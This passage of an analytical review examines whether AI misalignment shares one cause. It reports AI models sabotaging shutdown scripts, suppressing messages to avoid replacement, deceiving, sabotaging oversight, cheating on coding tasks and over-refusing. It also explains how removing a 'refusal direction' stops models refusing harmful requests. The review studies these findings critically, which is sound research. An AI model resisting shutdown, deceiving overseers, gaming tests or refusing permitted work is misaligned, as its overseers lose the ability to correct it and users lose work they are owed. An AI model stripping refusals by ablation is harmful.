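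In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 in two stages. One set of models learned wrong answers to trivia questions and then the correct answers to the same questions. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Measure | Original models | After wrong answers | After correct answers | Share of the rise undone |
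|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies | .07 | .71 | .43 | 44% |
| Harmful stated intentions | .00 | .92 | .09 | 90% |
| Self-description as harmful | .04 | .62 | .14 | 83% |

Across 15 versions of the models, including some trained on code, the correlations between the three measures ranged from .79 to .90. Vaugrante and colleagues take this as a sign of one underlying alignment state. But if both stages had acted only through that state, the second would have undone the same share of the rise on each measure. Instead, the models' descriptions of themselves recovered much further than their replies did. The scoring may explain part of the difference, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so one bad reply keeps it high. Still, the example shows that measures can correlate strongly across a set of models without changing in proportion.

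Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a confound in their own experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice until it gave harmful answers to harmless questions, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to stop the harmful answers, and further training on risky advice did not bring them back. But the safe answers in their data were unintentionally much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, so the apparently lasting effect had depended on the difference in length.

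Rao and colleagues conclude that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, not that it is absent. Their evidence comes mostly from one model. They and Schreiber and Goldstein agree that the training hardly affected how models respond to openly harmful requests, which is another limit on the breadth of emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, GPT-4o refused 99.0 per cent of such requests after secure code and 98.1 per cent after insecure code. This result is hard to reconcile with a general factor that loads heavily on refusals, since the scores had plenty of room to fall.

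### Changing the situation or the instructions

Researchers can also leave the systems as they are and change the test. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK AI Security Institute in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as suppress a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. They varied 12 features of these workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

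Six of the features were "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system that misbehaves to achieve something. They included a threat to replace the AI, a conflict between its goals and those of humans, and whether the misbehaviour would work. The other six, such as the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to act independently, were not strategic. Järviniemi and colleagues set each feature at random and independently of the rest, so that the effect of a threat, for example, could be separated from that of a longer prompt.

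They measured effects as changes in odds. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent is a much larger proportional change in odds than a rise from 50 to 54 per cent, although both are four percentage points. The choice of scale also matters for the proportionality test, because a behaviour that is already rare can't fall by many percentage points. An analyst who measures the shifts in log odds should estimate the loadings on that scale too.

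Strategic and non-strategic features explained behaviour about equally well, with the strategic share between 30 and 70 per cent for most models. More capable models did not rely more on the strategic features. Järviniemi and colleagues find it unclear whether a share of about half is high or low, and such a share doesn't mean that a model has "half a goal". A strategic feature can also change behaviour for mundane reasons. In one environment, a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always complied unless the purchase involved a conflict between the AI's goals and those of humans. When it did, they often asked the user for clarification instead, which counted as unsanctioned behaviour but may have been only caution.

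The feature closest to a test of goals is whether the misbehaviour would work. A system that suppresses a message to avoid being replaced has no reason to do so if it will be replaced anyway. Changing this feature had only small effects. Järviniemi and colleagues read this as some evidence that the misbehaviour is not strongly driven by its consequences. They add that their prompts often conveyed this information more subtly than they conveyed threats, so the models may have missed it.

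If one tendency lay behind the misbehaviour in all 11 environments, a change that strengthened it should have raised the misbehaviour in all of them. Stated goals and goal conflicts came close to doing this. Where they had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction in 92 per cent of cases. The effects of threats were less consistent, and those of oversight less consistent still. Effects that agree only in direction are also weaker evidence of a single tendency than effects that agree in proportion.

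Järviniemi and colleagues warn that anyone who repeats such work could overestimate the effect of a change. Suppose a tester keeps adjusting a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of that drop would probably have followed any change, because the tester had selected a version that happened to provoke the model. The researchers reduced this problem by testing their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and on randomly chosen models.

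Experiments on shutdown show how much the wording of an instruction can matter. Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 initial runs so that it could finish a set of problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the same environment and read the reasoning of its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed to be trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

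This is good evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation in that model and environment. It is weaker evidence that no such drive exists, because a clear instruction may outweigh a drive without removing it. The result doesn't extend to every model. Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and found that resistance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, stricter instructions mostly reduced resistance, but Grok 4's rose from 93 to 97 per cent.

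These experiments measured only resistance to shutdown, so they can't show whether it shares a cause with the other behaviours in group A. A tester could find out by adding different instructions to all three group A tests. Telling the systems that shutdown takes priority might reduce only their resistance to it. If the systems interfere with controls to finish the task, telling them that the task no longer matters should reduce all three behaviours.

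### What a joint shift leaves open

If a treatment lowers all six behaviours in proportion to their loadings, and the controls rule out side effects, the behaviours very probably have something in common, but it need not be a goal. It could be a persona, a character the model has learned to play. A model playing a malicious assistant might both resist shutdown and lie about its work. It could also be a habit of continuing regardless of what anyone says, or a general weakness in following instructions. Steering the model's internal features instead of retraining it would not rule out these alternatives either.

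To tell these apart, the tester can try the treatment in more than one situation. System P from the earlier comparison resists permanent shutdown in 80 per cent of trials and temporary shutdown in 10 per cent. A treatment that weakens a goal of continuing to run might reduce the 80 per cent to 40 but should leave the 10 per cent roughly unchanged, because a temporary shutdown hardly threatens that goal. A treatment that makes the system more compliant should reduce both rates. If it divides the odds of resistance by six, the rates will be 40 and about 2 per cent, and a few hundred trials would be enough to distinguish 2 per cent from 10. A persona that includes a fear of being switched off would give the same results as the goal, so the tester should also check whether the pattern persists when the model plays a different character.

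A goal can also fail the proportionality test, because behaviours that serve it can replace one another. If a developer trains a system to accept shutdown without weakening its goal of continuing to run, its resistance to shutdown will fall, but its attempts to widen its permissions may rise. One goal can therefore produce shifts in opposite directions, which a single factor with positive loadings on tests of both behaviours can't do.

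## Looking for the goal inside the model

Behavioural experiments often can't show whether a factor comes from a goal, a persona or a habit, so some researchers examine the model's internals.

Full mechanistic support for a goal claim would consist of three findings. The first is that the model has an internal state that carries information about an outcome, such as whether it will still be running tomorrow. The second is that the model uses that state to choose its actions, so changing the state changes what it does. The third is that the state accounts for the behaviours that load on the factor. Without the third finding, a researcher may have found a goal that doesn't explain the factor.

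To link such a state to the factor, a researcher has to measure its strength in many systems. If that strength correlates at .72 with each A test in the invented battery, the state accounts for the whole correlation of .52 between those tests (.72 × .72). If it correlates at only .4, the state accounts for .16, and most of the correlation between the tests has another source. The strength is hard to measure because each model may encode the same information differently, and outsiders can't inspect closed models.

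### Reading a state and changing it

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. We can treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space may correspond to something we can describe, such as how harmful a request is.

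A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from the activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might extract today's date from the activations of a system that is about to resist a shutdown, although the date has nothing to do with the resistance. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler information.

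A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researcher does not have to specify the features in advance, so the network can find ones the researcher had not thought of. The researcher then reads the texts that activate each feature most and names the feature based on them. These texts show when the feature is active, but not what effect it has on the model.

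*Steering* means changing the activations while the model runs. To push the activations x along a direction r with strength α, the researcher computes

x′ = x + αr

To remove the direction instead, which researchers call ablation, the researcher computes

x′ = x − (x · r) r

where r has a length of 1 and x · r is how far x extends along it. If behaviour changes, the direction can affect that behaviour. But a strong push may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, so adding a direction shows what could cause a behaviour, not what normally does. Ablation gives better evidence on the normal cause, although a behaviour may survive it because the model has another route to the same result.

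### A map with the target on it

The grid-maze study by Arghal and colleagues, in which a model sometimes collected a useless key, combined behavioural tests with probes. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, received the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose one move at a time.

Arghal and colleagues first rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the starting point with the target, all of which left the task equally difficult. These changes did not significantly affect the model's performance, which is evidence against its following a simple habit such as always heading right. Irrelevant objects did affect it. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the target in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grids without a key.

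A small neural network could identify the contents of about 70 per cent of squares from activations taken just before the model began its reasoning. The resulting map was blurred, but its estimate of the target's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39 per cent of squares on grids where the neural network identified 76 per cent.

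As the model reasoned, accuracy on the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning than after it, but even before it the probe got all of the next five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Guessing each move at random would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, which is easy to beat because paths contain straight stretches. If each move repeats the last with a probability of .6, choosing one direction at random and repeating it gets all five moves right about 3 per cent of the time.

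Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent were right on the map that the probe recovered from the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This seems plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. In open parts of a grid, two of the four moves often bring the model closer to the target, so some wrong moves would be right by chance on a map with the target in the wrong place.

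To find out whether the model uses this information, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from runs where the target or the model's position was different. Changing a single layer at the probed tokens had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't identify which internal state determines the move. The researchers call the causal link between this information and the model's moves an open challenge.

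Even if the map guides the moves, it isn't the goal, because a model told to avoid the target would need the same map. To find the goal, a researcher would have to identify what differs inside the model between seeking the target and avoiding it, and show that changing this turns approach into avoidance. The target in this study also came from the prompt, whereas a drive behind group A would have to operate without anyone asking for it.

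### One direction for refusal, or several

Researchers have better causal evidence about refusal. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* cites some of it to support inferring a shared refusal mechanism from one dominant factor. The paper's data come from 61 configurations of only 16 models, most of which it ran at several settings for randomness. It did not examine the internal workings of any of them.

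The evidence for the factor itself is also weaker on a second dataset, where the ratio was 3.31 rather than the headline 7.37. That is just above the paper's threshold of 3, and the paper calls the result borderline. xAI's Grok models may also have a large influence on the factor. Some Grok configurations gave unsafe responses up to 28.1 per cent of the time, while no other company's exceeded 11.8 per cent. The factor could partly reflect the difference between some Grok models and all the others. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show whether it does.

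*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) provides causal evidence about what happens inside the models it studied. For each model, the paper computed a direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction left the models largely unable to refuse 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

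A shared refusal direction within a model doesn't explain why refusals of different harms correlate across models. One component of a model might recognise requests about weapons, another might recognise requests about fraud, and both might trigger refusal through the same direction. Removing that direction would stop both kinds of refusal. But if developers train the two components separately, the models best at refusing weapons requests need not be better at refusing fraud, and the correlation across models could be zero. So we can't infer one factor across models from one direction in each model. The reverse inference fails too, because training separate mechanisms together can make refusals correlate without a shared direction.

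There is also evidence against a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions from eleven sets of prompts. Some sets contained harmful requests. Others contained prompts that asked for things the model can't do, treated it as human, left out necessary information, or were harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two directions was typically between .4 and .6 (it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles), and several pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals tended to cluster together.

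A cosine of about .5 between two directions may not show that the two kinds of refusal have anything in common. Most of the directions run from the average of the same pool of benign prompts to the average of one set of refusal prompts. If the averages of two refusal sets are as far from each other as each is from the benign average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, and the angle between the two directions is 60°, which has a cosine of .5.

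The interventions are more informative. Adding any of the eleven directions made the model refuse more harmful and more benign requests, in similar proportions but in different styles. Some of this similarity follows from geometry, because moving α along one direction also moves α/2 along any direction that has a cosine of .5 with it. Removing directions gave a clearer result. Without the direction for safety refusals, the model stopped making most refusals on safety grounds, but it still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete, ambiguous, humanising and unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, and found a core of features shared by different kinds of refusal and other features specific to one kind or style.

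These results partly support the multilingual study's conclusion, because that study dealt only with safety harms. Refusals of different harms seem to share a mechanism in the small open models that Joad and colleagues tested. But the multilingual study's factor analysis contributed nothing to this evidence, and the paper itself acknowledges secondary directions. A shared refusal mechanism would also be a common cause rather than a goal, unless someone could say what outcome the refusals serve.

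### Whether a persona is a goal

Researchers have also looked for a common cause in models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. The copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find what had changed, the researchers ran a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model before and after training.

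The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each. They mainly studied the ten that produced the most misaligned answers. Steering the fine-tuned copies in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment. This is useful extra evidence because the researchers had chosen the ten by their effect on the original model. The strongest of the ten, which they named "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned copy than in any aligned one.

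Wang and colleagues then measured several kinds of misbehaviour separately, and the features had different effects.

| Feature | Texts that activate it most | Distinctive effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Speech by morally questionable characters | More illegal recommendations, but not more factual errors |
| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | More factual errors |
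| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | More satirical or absurd answers |

Models fine-tuned on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's profile of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. The toxic persona feature could therefore perfectly distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones without explaining everything the misaligned models did. A factor that summarised their misbehaviour in one number would have the same limitation.

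In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that character is a latent control variable, a stable disposition that fine-tuning instils and that governs behaviour across tasks. To test this, they trained two open models on answers written in the style of an evil, a sycophantic or a "hallucinating" assistant. A model trained on one subject showed the same character on others, and training on evil answers hardly affected the model's general knowledge.

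This transfer is less surprising than what happened to GPT-4o, because the training data displayed the character openly. Wang and colleagues' bad-advice data produced almost no misalignment in the same two models, so how far the effects of narrow training spread seems to depend heavily on the model. Su and colleagues also found that the more a model's activations moved along an "evil" direction, the more evil its answers were, though they acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Wang and colleagues' steering results are better evidence that a persona feature can control behaviour.

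Character, defined as a disposition that governs behaviour across tasks, could be the common cause of a factor, but this definition doesn't mention an outcome. An evil assistant may give dangerous medical advice because it aims to make the user ill, or because that is how evil assistants talk. If the user promised to do the opposite of whatever the model recommends, an assistant that aimed at harm and believed the user should recommend the right treatment, while one that only talked like an evil assistant would still recommend the wrong one. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, which sounds more like a way of talking than a plan to cause harm.

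A character can also have goals that belong only to the role. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret agent who has to tell the US president whether classified documents are safe. The model lied, but it described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. In similar scenarios, models almost always dropped the role when a tester told them they could. Smith and colleagues compare the model to an actor, who says false things on stage without trying to deceive the audience.

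A persona is therefore not a goal, although it may include one. If a model resists shutdown only while playing a rogue computer, anyone who attributes a goal to it should say so and describe what makes the model adopt that role. The distinction matters more for predicting behaviour than for assigning blame, since a system with access to real tools can do real damage while playing a part. The distinction also affects how to interpret the factor, because Group A may measure how readily systems adopt a role familiar from science fiction. In that case, high scorers need not have any goal outside that role.

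### The old problems inside the network

Choosing a direction inside a network resembles choosing axes for a factor. The 2024 refusal paper found its direction by subtracting averages. Joad and colleagues also built directions by averaging several autoencoder features. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) instead searches for a direction whose removal makes the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. These methods can produce different directions. Unlike rotated factors, which fit the same correlations equally well, these directions can have different effects when researchers intervene on them. But the eleven refusal directions had nearly the same effect on refusal rates when Joad and colleagues added them, so steering doesn't always give a reason to choose one direction over another.

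Feature names can also mislead. One of Wang and colleagues' ten features responds to first-person narrative and another to miscellaneous fiction. Both can steer GPT-4o towards misalignment, though their names don't suggest this. The vocabulary most closely associated with the toxic persona feature includes "killing" and "attackers", but also "/car" and "allot". "Quoted villains" would describe the feature's most activating texts about as well as "toxic persona", but it sounds much less like something that could control a model.

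Researchers often use a language model to name a feature by describing the texts that activate it. A scoring test then checks whether the description helps to identify where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to versions of them whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. Like Armstrong and Soelberg's random employee ratings, the random networks gave results that were easy to name, even though they had learned nothing.

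The random networks' scores probably come from the text. A feature that is active whenever a certain word appears is easy to describe, and an untrained network can pass on that pattern. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The toxic persona feature is unlikely to be an artefact of this kind, because it responds to long passages rather than to particular words. Anyone who reports a "goal feature" should still run the same search on a randomised copy of the model, as Heap and colleagues recommend.

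### Testing a label on new behaviour

Smith and colleagues raise a problem that better probes would not solve. To train a detector for a mental state, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the state is present. They can often tell with animals, because they know roughly what animals want (food, safety, mates) and can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same action.

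The usual remedy is to change what the model believes and watch how it responds. But a prompt that describes a new situation may change the model's beliefs or may only lead it to play a part. Ordinary conversation also includes no action to compare with the model's words, so Smith and colleagues suggest that agents with tools may be easier to study. A probe for self-preservation has the same problem. If a researcher trains it on transcripts of systems resisting shutdown, it will learn whatever distinguishes those transcripts, which could be a habit or a role rather than a goal.

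Failing to find a goal inside the model doesn't rule one out either. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect such moves, although the program finds each one through a general search of possible positions and may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks. On Dennett's account, a system could similarly have a goal that nothing inside it represents, which the representational account rules out.

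Despite these difficulties, some labels are better than others. A researcher can select and name a feature using some behaviours, then test whether the name also fits others. Wang and colleagues' results provide a partial test of this kind. They selected the toxic persona feature using models trained on bad advice, but it was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on their main misalignment test, yet it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight. The feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of a training set was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the data was bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code.

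So the feature carries information beyond the behaviour the researchers used to find it. This doesn't confirm its name, because "unreliable speaker" would have predicted much the same. A useful test has to use cases where different names lead to different predictions.

For group A, such a test could start from system P, which resists 80 per cent of permanent shutdowns and 10 per cent of temporary ones. Suppose a researcher finds a feature whose activity differs between the two cases, and P resists less when the researcher copies the feature's value from runs with a temporary shutdown into runs with a permanent one. The table lists three possible names for the feature and the results to expect under each if the researcher makes the same change in two new scenarios.

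| Name for the feature | Switching off logs that could lead to permanent shutdown | Exceeding a spending limit unrelated to shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system will run again | Less often | No change |
| Whether the prompt mentions a restart | No change | No change |
| General readiness to interfere | Less often | Less often |

The researcher should write down the predictions first and, as a control, make changes of the same size in random directions. If the results match the top row, information about one outcome affects at least two different means of achieving it. Repeating the experiment in many systems would test whether the feature helps explain the factor. If it does, changing the feature should reduce group A behaviour more in systems with high factor scores than in those with low ones. If the change makes the same difference in both, the feature may well be part of a goal,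 but it doesn't explain why some systems score higher than others.

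## A published general alignment factor put through the checks

*Pressure Reveals Character*, by Nora Petrova and John Burden, reports the "general alignment factor" mentioned at the start. Its 904 scenarios test 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human oversight) and scheming. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the finances of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model objects, the user replies that WeWork and Uber lost money too, then cites a co-founder of the start-up programme Y Combinator. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, compares each conversation with a list of pass and fail criteria and scores it from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

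Petrova and Burden ran a principal component analysis on the scores of 24 models for the 37 behaviours. The correlations between behaviours averaged .54, and 95.3 per cent of them were positive. The first component captured 60.2 per cent of the variance and the second 7.8 per cent. Cronbach's alpha was .978. Loadings on the first component ran from −.113 for self-preservation to .963 for strategic deception. The first component correlated at .72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the 19 models that had a score on that index.

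The researchers conclude that alignment "behaves as a unified construct" and compare it to g, the general factor of intelligence. They never call the factor a goal. They warn that the structure may be unstable with fewer models than behaviours, that AI judges may share blind spots, and that many scores were near the maximum. Most importantly, they say the correlations could reflect either a real construct or developers applying similar training to many objectives at once. The abstract omits the training explanation. So does the summary by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research and lists the paper among its publications. Prolific calls the unified construct the "most interesting structural finding".

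### Determinacy and rotation

Suppose the component is a factor on which all 37 behaviours load equally. An average correlation of .54 then implies loadings of .73, and the determinacy formula given earlier gives a ρ² of about .98. Any two sets of factor scores that fit the data would correlate at .95 or more and would put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order, so indeterminacy in the scores is not a serious problem for this study.

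Some of that precision comes from overlap between the tests. Deception and strategic deception correlate at .93, although they belong to different categories. Deception also correlates at .94 with boundary erosion, which tests whether a model resists improper requests that gradually escalate.

The rotation check depends on the decision to keep a single component, which Petrova and Burden based on parallel analysis. The first eigenvalue was 22.28, against a random-data threshold of 5.34, so the behaviours clearly share a strong pattern. The second eigenvalue, about 2.9, fell below the threshold. But with 24 models, chance alone produces large eigenvalues, so a real second dimension of moderate size would also fall below the threshold.

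Suppose the behaviours formed two groups of nearly equal size, with correlations of .66 within each group and .52 between them. The first two components would then capture about 60 and 8 per cent of the variance, as they do in the study. An analyst could describe the same data with two factors that correlate at .79. One dominant component shows that most of the behaviours rise and fall together across these models. It does not show whether they share one tendency or two closely related ones, let alone how many causes there are.

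The result also depends on which behaviours are in the battery. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and factor-analysed them. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted badly. They preferred three correlated factors, which explained 77 per cent. They named these refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. One of the eight benchmarks rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on it correlated at between −.67 and −.77 with scores on two benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests.

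None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours is specifically about this kind of over-refusal. A model that refuses too readily may therefore lose few points on their tests, and adding a few tests of over-refusal might have broken the pattern of positive correlations.

### Four names for one component

The name "alignment" comes from the battery, since Petrova and Burden chose every behaviour as an aspect of alignment, but the loadings suggest something narrower. The four highest, all above .95, are for strategic deception, preference falsification, deception, and manipulation resistance. The five lowest are for corrigibility (.468), respecting the proper order of instructions (.428), evaluation awareness (.365), sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance (.232), and self-preservation (−.113). Several of these five are the behaviours that matter most to people who worry about losing control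 of AI. Some of the loadings are probably low because the models differed too little on those behaviours for a strong correlation to show. For instance, all 24 models scored between 4.4 and 5 on evaluation awareness.

*Training investment* is at least as good a name for the component. Closed-source models averaged 4.05 and open-source models 3.41, and the nine lowest-ranked models were all open-source. Petrova and Burden think this is probably because the big laboratories invest more in alignment training and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). If so, the component may largely rank developers by effort. As with the two training stages in the invented battery, that effort could have produced one general disposition in each model or 37 separate habits. Openness can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B ranked seventh.

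Capability is another possible explanation for the component. Petrova and Burden infer from its correlation of .72 with the component that capability explains about 52 per cent of the variance. But with 19 models, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about .39 to .88, so the share could be anywhere from 16 to 78 per cent. It would also be better to adjust each behaviour for capability and then repeat the component analysis than to correlate capability with the finished component, as they did.

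A rough calculation suggests that a general factor would probably remain after that test, but would be weaker. If the loadings are equal and capability is related to the behaviours only through the general factor, the adjustment would lower the average correlation from .54 to .36 and the first component's share from 55 to 38 per cent. The starting share is slightly below the published 60.2 per cent because the calculation assumes equal loadings.

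Other studies find a looser link with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents use dangerous capabilities, reports that this tendency is "largely decoupled" from general capability. It measured capability by LMArena ratings, which are based on people's votes between chatbot answers, while the Epoch AI index now combines 41 benchmarks. The results may differ because the capability measures are different.

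The third rival is *the judge's general impression*. People who rate others on several qualities tend to let an overall impression affect every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for this effect in 12 AI judges of student essays. When a judge scored several qualities of an essay in one request, a common impression influenced the scores. Scoring each quality in a separate request halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the AI judges had a stronger halo effect than trained people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its AI judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs to limit this effect.

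In Petrova and Burden's study, the judge considered all the criteria for a conversation and then gave it an overall score. A halo effect within one conversation can't by itself make scores for 37 behaviours correlate, because different behaviours were scored from different conversations. But a model's writing style is much the same in all of them. If the judge gives higher scores to careful, tactful prose, a model that writes that way will score slightly higher on every behaviour.

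Petrova and Burden checked their judge against other judges. On about 450 transcripts, its scores correlated at .77 with those of GPT-5.2 and .72 with those of Gemini 3 Pro. On 50 transcripts, they correlated at .84 with human ratings. After adjusting for differences in how the judges used the scale, Claude's advantage with a Claude judge was .01 points. These results make the judge's favouring its own model family an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a bias shared by all three judges.

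Agreement on the fail criteria was much worse. The paper measures agreement with F1, which is 1 when the judge and the human raters mark exactly the same criteria and 0 when they have none in common. F1 for the fail criteria was .11, which means that for every criterion both sides marked, about sixteen were marked by only one. The study's website, *Alignment Leaderboard*, gives .33 instead, or about four to one, and .66 for the pass criteria. It attributes the low figure to how rarely the fail criteria were triggered.

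Rarity does make F1 unstable in such a small sample. But even at the higher figure, the judge and the human raters agree well on how good a reply is but poorly on what is wrong with it. We would expect this pattern if the scores mostly reflected a general impression.

The scoring method may matter in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study too. Language models scored all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, text matching scored both on the contextual-harm factor, and a classifier and an automatic text-comparison metric scored the two on the truthfulness factor. Each factor therefore corresponds to a different kind of scoring, and the contextual-harm factor might partly reflect what text matching detects.

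OpenAI's study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, supports the same conclusion. Its 33 alignment evaluations came from many sources, and their average correlation across 13 OpenAI models was only .107. The first component captured 28.2 per cent of the variance. Petrova and Burden used one main AI judge and models from nine providers, either of which could have enlarged their first component. To separate these effects, they could have people score half of the behaviours and the AI judge score the other half. If the judge's impression is responsible, behaviours scored by different raters should correlate much less than behaviours scored by the same rater.

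These explanations can all be partly true, since a developer with more money can train models that are more capable, behave better and write more agreeably. The name "first component of 37 behaviour ratings" is duller than "general alignment factor", but it doesn't favour any one explanation.

### The self-preservation loading

Self-preservation is the only behaviour with a negative loading. Petrova and Burden suggest that it may be unrelated or even opposed to general alignment and may need targeted training. They connect this to a possible tension between pursuing a task persistently and accepting shutdown.

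The figure of −.113 is too uncertain to show that self-preservation runs against the general pattern. Treated as a correlation across 24 independent models, it has a 95 per cent interval from about −.49 to .30. The same is true of the strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and any other behaviour. It was −.26, with an interval from about −.60 to .16, and was the lowest of all 666 correlations in the study.

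The paper also interprets the sign inconsistently. In the rubric's example, a user asks whether the model would want its kill switch removed. A model that clearly supports human control scores 5, and one that argues against oversight scores 1. A high score therefore means *less* self-preservation, so a negative loading means that models with higher general scores showed slightly *more* of it.

In the results section, Petrova and Burden state the opposite, that models scoring high on the general factor "show reduced self-preserving behaviour". That would be correct if they had reversed the scores before the analysis. But then self-preservation would fit the general pattern, with no exception to explain. Their suggestion that general alignment training might not reduce self-preservation makes sense only if they kept the rubric's scoring. The interval is too wide to support either reading.

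The self-preservation test's loading is modest evidence against the most obvious candidate for a goal behind the factor, which is to keep running. If low-scoring models misbehaved because they wanted to keep running, the loading should be large and positive, but its interval stops at .30. The evidence is only modest because the model in the example is asked what it would prefer and isn't given a chance to resist a shutdown.

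### Evidence beyond the correlations

Petrova and Burden suggest that a model's general score might predict its performance on untested behaviours, and that training on one property may transfer to others. Both hypotheses are sensible, but Petrova and Burden did not test them. OpenAI's study tested similar hypotheses for its own component.

| Kind of evidence | Petrova and Burden | OpenAI's study |
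|---|---|---|
| Predictive | None outside the battery; comparison with real incidents left to future work | Average rank correlation of .288 with the evaluation left out, or .165 after adjusting for capability |
| Interventional | None | Training on health conversations improved 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects |
| Mechanistic | None | None |

The interventional result is the most impressive. Two models received identical training for 95 per cent of the computing time. For the rest, one was trained on health conversations and rewarded for beneficial behaviour. It did better on evaluations outside health, including a test of whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. In a related experiment with conversations on many subjects, the gains disappeared when OpenAI kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. The gains therefore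 seem to depend on the reward for beneficial behaviour, not just on the choice of conversations.

That is good evidence that some of the behaviours share a cause in OpenAI's models, but weaker evidence that one factor lies behind them all. The model trained on many subjects also refused more often on the alignment evaluations, in 23.9 per cent of cases against 13.2 per cent for its baseline. In pairs of answers where neither model refused, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose by .218, while its anti-scheming score rose by only .002. The proportionality test described earlier could show whether such uneven shifts are compatible with a single factor, but it requires each evaluation's loading. The result also may not apply to Petrova and Burden's component, which comes from a different battery.

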